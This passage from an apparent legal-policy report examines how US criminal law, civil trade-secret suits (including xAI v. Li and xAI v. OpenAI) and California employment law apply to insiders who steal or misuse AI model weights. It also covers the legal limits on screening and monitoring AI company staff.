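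### Insiders who held state secrets

Jonathan Toebbe was a Navy engineer with access to submarine reactor designs. In 2020 he mailed a foreign government a package containing a sample of Restricted Data and an offer to sell more. That government gave the package to the FBI, and an undercover agent posed as the buyer. Toebbe left memory cards at agreed hiding places, including one card inside a peanut butter sandwich, while his wife Diana kept watch. Both pleaded guilty to conspiring to communicate Restricted Data. In November 2022 a judge, who had earlier rejected plea deals with shorter terms, sentenced him to a little over 19 years and her to almost 22. Her sentence was longer partly because she had written to him from jail, urging him to lie about her role.

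Most of the difference between the Toebbes' sentences and Ding's comes from what the Toebbes did. They delivered secrets to someone they believed represented a foreign state, and took about $100,000 in cryptocurrency in return. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding sent Google's files to anyone, or even opened them after the upload. If he had sold the files to a foreign government, he could have faced 15 years on each espionage count.

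Harold Martin's case is closer to Ding's. Martin, a contractor for the National Security Agency, took classified material home for some twenty years, and prosecutors never showed that he gave any of it away. In 2019 a judge sentenced him to nine years for illegally keeping it. The maximum was ten years, the same as for each of Ding's seven counts of trade secret theft. The government did not have to prove that Martin meant to profit or that the material had commercial value. The Espionage Act therefore makes it easier than trade secret law does to convict someone who only hoarded secrets.

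Federal sentencing guidelines, which advise judges but do not bind them, widen the gap. The recommended sentence for a first offender who passes national defence secrets to a foreign government starts at roughly 17 to 22 years, regardless of the information's monetary value. The recommended sentence for stealing trade secrets starts at six months or less and rises mainly with the money at stake. That amount could be very large for a frontier model, because judges may consider what a secret cost to develop.

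Chenguang Gong received almost four times Ding's sentence under the same statute. Gong, an engineer at a private company near Los Angeles, copied more than 3,600 files to his own storage devices in 2023, about half of them after accepting a job with a competitor. The files included blueprints for sensors that detect missile launches. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft, and in November 2025 a judge sentenced him to 46 months and a $100,000 fine, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Like Ding, he had applied to Chinese talent programmes, but he stressed military uses in his applications. An Israeli citizen received a much lighter sentence, time served, for conspiring to steal semiconductor designs, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

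Gong's sentence shows that Chhabria could lawfully have given Ding much more than a year. The trade-secret statute is weaker than the nuclear one, which allows life imprisonment, but the facts of the case and the judge's view of them mattered more to Ding's short sentence than the statutory maximum did.

### Misuse and sabotage without theft

An insider at an AI company can do serious harm without stealing anything. Suppose an engineer whose job allows access to an unreleased model uses it to look for weaknesses in a bank's computers. The model never leaves the company and the engineer copies no trade secret, so the Economic Espionage Act probably does not apply.

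The obvious alternative is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation, or who exceed their authorised access to obtain information. Prosecutors used to argue that employees exceeded authorised access if they used it for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database that he was entitled to use, though not for that purpose. The Court held, by six votes to three, that a person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders.

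An engineer who is allowed to use the model therefore commits no access offence by misusing it. If the engineer used it to break into a bank, the break-in would be a crime, and a serious attempt might be too. Before that point, the company may only be able to discipline or dismiss the engineer. A soldier who misused the model in the same way against orders would already have committed an offence.

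After *Van Buren*, a company's technical controls also affect what prosecutors can charge. It can be a federal crime for an engineer to open the folder that holds the weights without permission to access it. The case is much weaker if the whole research staff can open the folder and only a written policy forbids browsing. The Court left open whether a policy alone could put a folder off limits.

Prosecutors have better tools against sabotage. A separate part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to send code or commands that intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, even if the saboteur was allowed to log in. "Damage" includes any impairment to the integrity of data or a program, and the maximum sentence is generally ten years if the losses reach $5,000. Davis Lu, a software developer at Eaton in Ohio, planted code that would lock out thousands of users if the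 company ever disabled his account, which it did in 2019. In 2025 a judge sentenced him to four years, far longer than Ding's term.

An engineer who secretly corrupted a model's training data would seem to commit the same offence, although prosecutors would need to distinguish sabotage from the bugs and failed experiments common in training. The Economic Espionage Act also prohibits altering or destroying a trade secret, but its theft provision requires intent to use the secret for somebody else's economic benefit, which a saboteur acting from spite or ideology may not have. Its espionage provision would apply if the saboteur meant to help a foreign government.

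The damage offence is least useful against the people who run the company, because it covers only damage done without authorisation. A chief executive who told engineers to give a model a hidden loyalty could claim to have authorised the change. Courts have limited this kind of defence for ordinary staff. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Thomas, an IT worker who deleted his employer's files and then argued that deleting files was part of his job. A chief executive's order would be a harder case than that of Thomas, who acted against his employer's interests and without its knowledge.

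### Whether prosecution deters

Tom Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, said the Justice Department brings only ten to twenty economic espionage cases a year, against thousands of incidents. If "thousands" means at least two thousand, that is at most one case per hundred incidents. Lyons is a former CIA officer whose organisation helps companies counter such theft, and he gave no source for the number of incidents. His total presumably includes hackers abroad, whom American police can rarely arrest. An employee in California who steals secrets probably faces a higher risk of prosecution, but nobody knows how much higher.

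Many thefts never reach a prosecutor because the company keeps quiet. Lyons told the senators that a public company may fear for its share price, and one with business in China may fear retaliation. Accounting rules do not force disclosure either, since a firm can rarely estimate what a stolen secret will be worth to a competitor. Courts can order restitution, as Chhabria did, so Lyons exaggerated slightly when he said that victims get nothing from a prosecution. But restitution of $190,000 would not persuade a company of Google's size to report a theft it preferred to hide.

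A company that does report a theft gives up control of the case. Google could supply evidence and witnesses, but prosecutors chose the charges and decided how to present the December download. Prosecutors' priorities can also change. In July 2026, a week into the trial, the Justice Department dropped its case against the state-owned companies that had bought DuPont's technology from Liew. It gave no explanation, after about 15 years of work on the wider prosecution. Politics may also affect which thefts prosecutors pursue. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, Chhabria said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding had another country been involved. If so, a company whose engineer takes secrets to an American rival may have to rely on a civil suit.

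Criminal law still reached an insider at a private company with no special status. The FBI searched Ding's home the day after Google asked for help, and a jury convicted him although nobody had shown that he used the files. Lyons also complained that investors who profit from stolen technology face no consequences. The October sanctions on MiraclePlus partly addressed this complaint. The government had first used the same law in February, against a Russian broker of stolen software exploits.

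Ding seems to have understood the danger of returning to the United States. In the autumn of 2023 he told a colleague in China that he wouldn't dare go back for some time, but in late December he returned to California, planning a short stay. If he had remained in Beijing, American prosecutors could have charged him but probably never tried him, since China does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

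## xAI v. Li: what a company can win in civil court

A company can also sue without waiting for a prosecutor. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken the secrets of its chatbot, Grok. Five days later a federal judge ordered him to surrender his devices and barred him from working on generative AI for a competitor until he no longer had xAI's files. xAI then sued OpenAI, which had offered Li a job, but lost that case.

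### What xAI alleged against Li

Li was one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers and helped train Grok. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) gives the company's account. When he joined in February 2024, he signed an agreement not to use or disclose confidential information except for his work, and to return all of it when he left. In the summer of 2025, xAI arranged for him to sell about $7 million of his shares. He received the last of the money on 25 July. xAI alleged that on the same day he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage and deleted system logs to hide it. He resigned three days later to join OpenAI, and on his last day he certified in writing that he had returned everything.

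xAI said it discovered the copying on 11 August, 17 days later, in a routine review of security logs. It wrote to Li that day demanding the files. By xAI's account, he came to two meetings with a criminal defence lawyer, admitted in a handwritten statement that he had taken the files, and agreed to let experts copy his devices and accounts. But he left out the password to the account that mattered most, xAI alleged. He had changed it on the day of the letter and now said he could not remember it. xAI sued on 28 August.

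One of xAI's claims rests on the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which Congress passed in 2016 so that owners of trade secrets could sue in federal court. The Act uses the same definition of a trade secret as the criminal law that prosecutors used against Ding, but the owner does not have to prove that the defendant meant to benefit anyone. At trial, the owner only has to show it is more likely than not that the defendant knowingly acquired, disclosed or used the secret by improper means, such as theft or breach of a duty of secrecy.

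### The restraining order

To get an emergency order, a company ordinarily has to show that it will probably win its case and that money could not later repair the harm it faces. xAI had prepared for the second requirement by having Li agree in the employment contract that any breach would cause "immediate and irreparable injury". On 2 September Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order.

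In its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave Li three business days to hand over the devices and online accounts he had used since joining xAI, which could be held for up to 14 days. He also had to supply the passwords and list every place he had kept the company's information. xAI's lawyers could question him under oath within ten days. Until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its information, he could not have any role in generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with their staff.

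The court order let xAI demand access to Li's personal devices, which Google could not do on its own with Ding's. If Li disobeyed, he risked fines or jail for contempt.

The day before xAI sued, FBI agents searched Li's home, car and hotel room and took phones, computers and notebooks, according to Li's court filings, which the law firm Beck Reed Riden describes in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves, and Li's lawyers argued that listing his devices and accounts could help prosecutors convict him. On 9 September, Judge Lin ruled that Li had to appear for questioning but could refuse to answer particular questions. The criminal investigation had secured evidence quickly, but it also made it harder for xAI to find out where its files had gone.

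OpenAI withdrew its job offer, and Li never worked there. The court scheduled a hearing for 2 December 2025 on a longer injunction. Lin's later rulings for OpenAI did not decide the case against Li. In the February 2026 ruling, she wrote that xAI might have valid claims against "a couple" of its former employees, according to MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026). There seems to be no public report of a judgment against Li, a settlement or criminal charges.

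### Why the suit against OpenAI failed

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025. It alleged that eight of its employees had left for OpenAI at around the same time, that several had been in touch with the same recruiter on the encrypted app Signal, and that Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code.

In its answer to the suit, OpenAI (2025) said it had not asked for or received the code. xAI had pointed to a link that the recruiter sent Li the day before the alleged copying. OpenAI said the link led to documents about pay and benefits, in a folder Li could not upload to. It added that xAI's own founders had come from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and accused xAI of suing to scare its staff out of leaving.

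On 24 February 2026 Lin dismissed the case but let xAI try again. At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would be a legal wrong. Lin found xAI had described what its former employees did, but not what OpenAI did. She had also been wary of punishing a company for hiring somebody who still had a rival's files. Before one hearing she said xAI's argument came within "a hair's breadth" of liability for "mere possession", according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit*.

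In March xAI filed a new version of the complaint, with allegations about how OpenAI had questioned and assessed Li while recruiting him. On 15 June Lin dismissed that version too, this time permanently. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, or that its engineers knew he might have revealed any, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). She reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about past projects, and that a ruling for xAI could have exposed them to a lawsuit whenever they did. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) quotes the passage.

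xAI's success against Li also hurt its case against OpenAI. As Beck Reed Riden points out, Li never started work there, so Lin had no reason to infer that OpenAI had used anything he took.

Even if Li had started work at the competitor, xAI would have struggled to prove that his files had influenced a model. In a 2019 case over self-driving cars, a judge inferred that a start-up was using a rival's code partly because the start-up demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after a key employee left the rival. AI companies release better models so often that a sudden improvement would be much weaker evidence. The best evidence would be in the competitor's internal records, but a company normally cannot demand those until its suit survives a motion to dismiss.

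xAI has appealed, arguing that Lin's decision sets "an impossibly high bar" for such claims, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). OpenAI has asked for $1 million in legal fees on the ground that xAI sued in bad faith to discourage its employees from leaving, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026) reports. Courts rarely award fees for that reason. But a company that sues former employees to stop them from joining rivals, and not to protect real secrets, would be misusing the law, and outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart.

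### What each remedy can do

Dismissal is the fastest remedy. Most California employees work "at will", so a company can dismiss them the same day without first proving misconduct. xAI could not use this remedy against Li, who had already resigned. A dismissed employee who thinks the real reason was unlawful can sue. Devin Kim, another former xAI engineer, alleges that the company fired him in September 2025 for complaining about Grok's safety, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Under California's whistleblower law, an employee must show that a protected complaint contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

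A dismissed employee normally also loses unvested equity, meaning shares or options not yet earned by staying long enough. At a frontier AI company these may be worth millions of dollars, and the company needs no court order to cancel them. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), California's Supreme Court upheld a stock plan that worked this way. But people who resign usually lose unvested equity too, so a rival eager to hire an engineer may already have offered to make up the loss. Vested equity is much harder to take back, although OpenAI threatened to do so in its exit agreements until 2024. Li had already cashed out $7 million of his shares.

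Many employment contracts send disputes to arbitration, a private hearing before a paid decision-maker. Arbitration can keep a company's secrets out of public records, and the loser has little chance of appeal. But an arbitrator generally has no power over anyone who did not sign the contract, such as a rival firm, and the winner may need a court to enforce the award. Employees can also use arbitration against the company. According to OpenAI, a finance executive who left xAI filed an arbitration demand accusing the company of unlawful activity.

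Arbitration can also be slow. In 2016 Google began arbitration against Anthony Levandowski, a self-driving car engineer who had left to found a start-up. The panel awarded Google $179 million, including interest and costs. A court confirmed the award in March 2020, and Levandowski filed for bankruptcy the same day.

A company that wins a trade secret case can recover its losses and the defendant's gains. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount. But a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which hardly any engineer could repay. If the engineer has moved abroad, the company may also have to persuade a foreign court to enforce the judgment. A rival company could afford to pay, but a claim against it requires evidence that it did something wrong itself.

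An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, can prevent harm before it happens. The Defend Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1836(b)(3)) lets judges restrain "actual or threatened misappropriation", but it does not let them bar someone outright from taking a job. Any conditions they place on a job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "and not merely on the information the person knows". Their orders must also respect state laws that protect people's freedom to work.

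California's law is especially strict. Since 1872 it has voided nearly every contract that restrains a person from a lawful profession, including non-compete clauses for employees. Since 2024 employees have been able to sue an employer that tries to impose one, even if they signed it in another state. California courts also reject "inevitable disclosure", the argument that a new job is so similar to the old one that the person is bound to use the former employer's secrets.

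The order against Li seems to fit these limits. It covered only generative AI, and it depended on the files he had allegedly kept, not on what he had learned. Once xAI confirmed that the files were gone, he would have been free to build a competing model using what he remembered about how xAI trained Grok, as long as he did not use or disclose its secrets. If he did disclose them, xAI would have had to notice, prove it and sue again, whereas a person who leaves classified work still faces criminal penalties for disclosing what they remember.

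The Act also lets a judge send federal marshals to seize property without warning the owner, to stop a secret from spreading. The company must show that it is likely to win, that the person has the secret and would hide or destroy it if warned, and that an ordinary injunction would not be enough. The judge must then hold a hearing within seven days. The Act reserves seizure for "extraordinary circumstances", and judges rarely order it.

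Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), people are not liable under trade secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity would protect an engineer who gave a regulator evidence of fraudulent safety tests, but not one who gave the same documents to a newspaper. Companies must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, and a company that doesn't cannot recover the extra damages or legal fees from an employee who had no notice of it.

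### An engineer who copies nothing

Suppose an engineer at a California AI company uses an unreleased model to find security flaws in popular software. The engineer's job includes access to the model, but company policy forbids private use. The engineer reads the answers on the screen, takes no weights, code or documents, and sells details of the flaws to a broker for $500,000. A month later the company finds the queries in its logs.

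| Remedy | Does it apply? | How fast? | Who must prove what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Yes | The same day | The company proves nothing beforehand; the engineer must show an unlawful reason to challenge it |
| Loss of unvested equity | Yes, if the stock plan provides for it | On dismissal | The company applies the plan; the engineer must show that it broke the plan's terms or the law |
| Injunction | Partly: it could forbid further sales and the destruction of evidence | Days or weeks | The company must show that it will probably win and faces irreparable harm |
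| Seizure | Almost certainly not | Days, where it does apply | The company would have to show that the engineer possesses a stolen trade secret |
| Damages | Yes for breach of contract; doubtful for trade secret theft | Usually more than a year | The company must show that a breach, and a resulting loss or gain, are more likely than not |
| Arbitration | Yes, if the contract requires it | Months or years | The same as for damages |

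The trade secret claim is doubtful because it is unclear whether someone who runs a secret model has "used" the secret. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), a California appeals court held that a customer who ran a program had not used its secret source code, and compared the customer to someone who eats a pie without seeing the recipe. An engineer with access to the weights is in a different position from a customer, and the federal Act also covers people who have a duty to limit their use of a secret. The company could argue on these grounds that the engineer used the secret by running the model, but it might well lose.

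A contract claim is stronger. xAI's agreement with Li barred him from using confidential information except as his work required, and a similar clause would probably cover the engineer's private use of the model. The company might have lost only a few thousand dollars of computing time. But under California's Labor Code, anything employees acquire through their employment, apart from their pay, belongs to the employer, so the company could also claim the $500,000.

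The company might also have a claim under California's computer misuse law, which xAI invoked against Li. That law forbids using computer services without permission and lets the owner sue, so it may apply to conduct that the federal hacking law no longer covers after *Van Buren*. Courts have disagreed about how far it applies to staff who had permission to log in.

None of these remedies gets the flaws back from the broker or from anyone who has bought them since. The company can protect the software's users only by reporting the flaws to the software's makers so they can fix them. That could mean admitting publicly that an employee misused an unreleased model, and a company worried about its reputation might prefer to dismiss the engineer quietly.

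### The case for relying on civil courts

Civil courts can still do a lot for a company that acts quickly. xAI had a binding order five days after it sued, even with a holiday weekend in between, and Li never went to work for the rival firm. The criminal case against Ding took 22 months from the first charges to a verdict, and prosecutors had to convince every juror beyond a reasonable doubt. xAI only had to persuade one judge that it would probably win. It did not have to prove a link to a foreign state or convince a prosecutor that the case was worth bringing.

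The order came quickly partly because Li's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the judge would issue one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). It is also unclear how much the order did to keep Li out of OpenAI. He was due to start there on 19 August, two weeks before Lin issued the order, but never did. Beck Reed Riden says that OpenAI withdrew its offer after the order, but also that it did so shortly after Li accepted, and he had accepted by 1 August. OpenAI might have dropped him anyway once it learned what xAI was alleging.

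The order came 39 days after the alleged copying, long enough to have sent the files elsewhere. Li had savings and a career in California to protect, and he attended meetings and obeyed at least some of the court's rules. A spy would probably have passed on the files and left the country before xAI checked its logs.

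## Screening and monitoring staff under California and federal employment law

Lawsuits and prosecutions usually begin after the secrets are gone, so an AI company has good reason to screen people before giving them access to its model weights and to monitor them afterwards. The government does both with people who hold security clearances. A private employer in California must follow employment, privacy and anti-discrimination laws that legislators mostly wrote with ordinary jobs in mind. These laws bar a few of the government's methods and attach conditions to many others.

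Suppose a company in San Francisco wants to hire an engineer who will have access to its model weights. The engineer comes from China, has parents in Shanghai and holds a green card. The company wants to investigate the candidate as thoroughly as the government would.

### The questionnaire and the background report

An applicant for a clearance fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and debts, among other things. A company can write its own version, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose a "Private SF-86" for all staff. Their draft, to which security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. At the top two levels, the company would also interview candidates and their referees. It would repeat its checks every 13 months for the most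 sensitive jobs and every 18 months for the least. An engineer who lied on the company's form, unlike one who lied on the government's, would normally face no penalty beyond losing the job.

The company also has to verify the engineer's identity. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who got American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. Meeting candidates in person would stop much of this, and no law prevents employers from doing so. But when an employer checks that a new hire may work in the United States, the new hire chooses which of the officially accepted documents to show. An employer that demands extra papers from people because they seem foreign breaks federal law.

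To check more than the engineer's own answers, the company would probably pay an outside firm for a background report. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act covers these reports as well as credit reports. Under the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, the company must tell the engineer in a separate document that it may obtain a report, and must get written permission. If it wants to reject the engineer even partly because of the report, it must first provide a copy.

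California adds the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA), which covers reports on a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. According to the text on FindLaw, a legal information site, the company must name the investigating firm and describe the nature and scope of the inquiry. An engineer who ticks a box on the form to request a copy must get it within three business days of the company receiving the report, whether or not the company has made a decision. A company that breaks the Act can owe the engineer at least $10,000. Even small mistakes can be unlawful; in 2019 a federal appeals court ruled against an employer's notice because it was not a stand-alone document, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's guide.

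The California Civil Code's *Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act* also restricts what the report may contain. The firm cannot include most damaging information that is more than seven years old, while investigators for a clearance may go back to when an applicant was 18. The seven-year limit does not apply where a government regulator explicitly requires an employer to check older records, but an AI company has no regulator to require that. If a neighbour says something damaging, the firm has to confirm it with another source, unless the neighbour is the best source available.

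The same procedure applies to repeat checks, because the Act covers reports used to decide whether to keep or promote someone. A 2019 California bill described the law as ambiguous on whether one consent covers later reports. Asking for consent each time is safest, but it warns the engineer that a check is coming.

### Whether the candidate may see the file

In his Senate testimony, Lyons said ICRAA in effect prevents companies from checking their staff for foreign influence. He argued that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". A foreign agent who read the assessment would learn what the investigators knew and might work out who had talked to them.

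The Act restricts companies less than Lyons suggested. It regulates reports by outside firms that charge for them, and a section in Justia's *2010 California Code* (2010) largely exempts an employer's own background investigations. The company's own analysts could read the engineer's publications, search Chinese corporate registers and write an assessment without having to give the engineer a copy under ICRAA. But another section, on FindLaw, would require them to share any public records they collected of arrests, convictions, lawsuits, tax liens or unpaid judgments. Even an outside firm can keep its sources secret unless the engineer sues.

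In-house files are not completely secret either. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, job applicants and employees can ask a large company for the personal information it holds about them, which can include conclusions it has drawn. Legal privilege would protect some of the file, but the company could not count on withholding all of it from the engineer.

ICRAA's rules on notice and copies also don't apply when an employer orders a report because it suspects the person of misconduct. The federal Act has a similar exemption, but Federal Trade Commission staff interpreted it as covering only current employees, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Closes Investigation Against Health Care Provider* (2015). If the company punishes an employee after such an investigation, it must give them a summary of the report but can leave out its sources, as Littler's *FACT and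 How It Affects FCRA and Employment Investigations* explains.

Lyons wants Congress to override the California statute. That alone would not solve his problem, because the federal Act would still entitle a rejected candidate to a copy of an outside firm's report. The Act has an exception that federal agencies can use but private employers cannot. An agency head can withhold the copy during a national security investigation after finding in writing that disclosure would, for example, endanger someone or expose classified information. The person gets a copy, without the classified parts, when the investigation ends.

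It is also unclear how much secrecy good vetting needs. Nuclear plants must tell people why they were refused access, yet they vet people much more strictly than any AI company is known to.

### The polygraph

The company cannot give the engineer a lie detector test before hiring. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bans most private employers from requiring or even suggesting such tests. Government employers are exempt, and federal agencies can test the staff of some defence and intelligence contractors. Some security firms and drug manufacturers can test certain job applicants.

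An ordinary employer can ask a current employee to take a polygraph while investigating a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage, if the employee had access to the missing property and the employer reasonably suspects them. It cannot dismiss anyone on the result alone, and California law forbids making the test a condition of keeping a job. If an AI company's model weights leaked, the company could ask a suspected engineer who had access to them to take a test, but the engineer could refuse.

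The polygraph ban may not weaken the company's security much. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraphs while selling secrets to Moscow. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for security screening of employees. The test may still deter some people or frighten them into confessing, which is one reason agencies keep using it.

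### Nationality and foreign ties

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, which includes birthplace and ancestry. In *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973), the Supreme Court held that an employer who hires only American citizens does not necessarily break this rule. If a company worried about Chinese espionage barred Chinese citizens from its model weights but allowed French citizens access, its policy would be much harder to defend, because it would single out one national group.

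Another federal law, 8 U.S.C. 1324b, forbids most employers from rejecting people because of their citizenship status. It protects American citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most green-card holders, including the engineer in this example. Someone on a temporary work visa is not protected from that kind of discrimination, but could still sue under Title VII, and perhaps under an 1866 civil rights law that guarantees everyone the same right to make contracts.

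Section 1324b and Title VII both have exceptions for national security, but a company cannot trigger them by itself. Section 1324b allows a citizenship restriction when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Title VII lets an employer turn away someone who has not met a security requirement imposed under a federal statute or executive order. A defence contractor can therefore refuse classified work to an engineer without a clearance. An AI company that adopted the five levels of Thiergart and colleagues would be following a private standard, which would not qualify it for either exception.

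Companies can also get the exceptions wrong. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for refusing to consider refugees and people with asylum for jobs. SpaceX had said export law required this. The department said it did not, since export law treats these groups, like green-card holders, much as it treats citizens. The government dropped the case in 2025, before any ruling on the merits.

The company faces less legal risk if it asks about conduct. It can ask every candidate for the job about foreign employers, payments, regular travel and contact with foreign officials. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends this approach and cites federal arms export rules, which let firms screen staff for "substantive contacts" with certain countries instead of relying on nationality alone.

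Questions about family are riskier. An engineer with parents in Shanghai may be more open to pressure from the Chinese state, but a company that rejected everyone with close relatives in China would mostly reject people of Chinese origin. Title VII and California law allow claims against a neutral hiring rule that has this effect, and the employer must then show that the rule is job-related and necessary. In 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such claims low priority, but individuals can still bring them.

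A company can already require staff to disclose outside work and dismiss those who lie about it, although Lyons suggested that companies need a new criminal law before they can dismiss members of foreign talent programmes. Detecting such a lie is harder, as Google found with Ding, because the records that would disprove it may be in China. Lyons also complained that a technology company has no way to know whether a new employee is drawing a second salary from a programme linked to the Chinese military.

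### Money, health, criminal record, politics and social media

California bars most employers from using credit reports in hiring, but one exception covers jobs with access to trade secrets. The company can check the engineer's credit if its notice identifies the exception it relies on, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). The report would show unpaid American debts but probably not a bank account in Shanghai.

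The Americans with Disabilities Act bars the company from asking about the engineer's health before making a job offer. After an offer, it may require a medical examination if everyone entering the same kind of job has one. California also requires the examination to be job-related and necessary for the business. A psychological test designed to reveal mental illness counts as a medical examination. Without a regulation like the one that covers nuclear plants, the AI company would have to convince a court that someone who writes training code needs such a test.

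Drug tests after a job offer are generally lawful. But since 2024, California has barred most employers from penalising people for using cannabis outside work and from asking applicants about past cannabis use. The ban does not cover jobs that require a federal background investigation or clearance. San Francisco has barred most employers from random drug testing since the 1980s.

The company can ask about criminal convictions only after making a conditional offer. It must then consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what it has to do with the job. Before making a rejection final, it must give the engineer at least five business days to respond. A recent conviction for hacking would probably justify withdrawing the offer. The company cannot consider an arrest that did not lead to a conviction, unless the case is still pending.

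California also forbids employers from controlling their staff's political activities. If the engineer belonged to a group campaigning for a halt to AI development, the company could not lawfully dismiss the engineer for it. It could still act if the engineer gave the group confidential files. The Constitution's protection of free speech binds only the government, so a private employer in most other states would have more freedom to control such activities.

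The company can read the engineer's public posts. It cannot ask for the password to a personal social media account or ask the engineer to open the account in front of an interviewer, but it can request relevant posts while investigating misconduct. Under a similar government policy, clearance investigators look at public posts but do not ask for passwords.

### Monitoring at work

The company has far more freedom once the engineer is using its systems. Federal law generally lets an employer read messages stored on its servers and monitor traffic on its network if employees have agreed to it. In *Holmes v. Petrovich* (2011), a California appeals court held that even an employee's emails to her lawyer were not private, because she had sent them from a company computer after the employer warned that it might inspect messages.

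If it gives notice, the company can record every file the engineer opens and every question the engineer puts to an internal model. It can also block personal storage devices and require a second person to approve any copying of the weights. Google and xAI were both able to keep useful logs under the law, but they acted on them too late.

Monitoring gets harder outside the company's own systems. California's constitutional right to privacy binds private companies as well as the government, and courts weigh the intrusion against the employer's reasons for it. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), an employer had hidden a camera in two employees' office to catch someone misusing a computer at night. The state's Supreme Court found that this intruded on the employees' privacy but ruled for the employer, because it had a serious reason and had limited the recording. Continuous secret filming of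 the whole research staff would be harder to justify.

California makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, or to put a tracker on a car without the owner's consent. A company also needs an engineer's permission to search their personal phone or home. If the engineer refuses, the company must go to court, as xAI did, or hope that the police obtain a warrant.

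Federal labour law protects employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, even if they have no union. Employers may not spy on this activity or punish employees for it, though managers and supervisors generally lack this protection. Logs used to detect spies reading documents outside their job can also expose organisers who do the same. In 2019 Google fired several employees who had been active in workplace protests, saying they had broken its data security rules. In 2020 a regional office of the National Labor Relations Board accused Google of unlawful surveillance and retaliation.

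Whistleblower protections also complicate monitoring. California forbids retaliation against employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or to a supervisor. Since January 2026, it has also protected staff at frontier AI companies who work on catastrophic risks and report serious dangers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. A security team that records everything typed on a work laptop could often identify who sent an anonymous report. To keep the channel anonymous, the company would have to limit who can search those records and for what purpose.

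Companies have sometimes used contracts to discourage such reports. In 2024 Senator Chuck Grassley pressed OpenAI over agreements that might silence its staff. The company replied that it had cancelled non-disparagement terms for current and former employees and that its policy protected reports to any government agency, according to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

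### What the company may do with this engineer

| Step | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire on past jobs, travel and outside income | Allowed | Everyone in the same job should get the same questions |
| Report from an outside firm | Allowed with conditions | Notice, written consent and a copy for the engineer |
| Research by the company's own analysts | Allowed with conditions | The company must share arrest and court records it collects |
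| Interviews with referees and neighbours | Allowed with conditions | An outside firm must usually confirm damaging statements |
| Polygraph before hiring | Barred | None of the exemptions covers an ordinary AI company |
| Polygraph after a theft | Allowed with conditions | Reasonable suspicion; the engineer may refuse |
| Rejection for Chinese origin or citizenship | Barred | Exceptions only where federal law, an executive order or a government contract requires it |
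| Questions about foreign contacts and payments | Allowed with conditions | The answers must not become a cover for rejecting one nationality |
| Credit report | Allowed with conditions | Permitted because the job involves trade secrets |
| Medical or psychological test | Allowed with conditions | Only after an offer, and only if the job makes it necessary |
| Random drug tests | Barred | San Francisco ordinance |
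| Criminal record check | Allowed with conditions | Only after an offer, with a chance to respond |
| Rejection for political activity | Barred | The company can still punish leaks |
| Access to private social media | Barred | Exception for investigations of misconduct |
| Logging the use of company systems | Allowed | Notice; no use of the logs against organisers or whistleblowers |
| Search of a personal phone or home | Allowed with conditions | The engineer's consent or a court order |

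### What companies choose not to do

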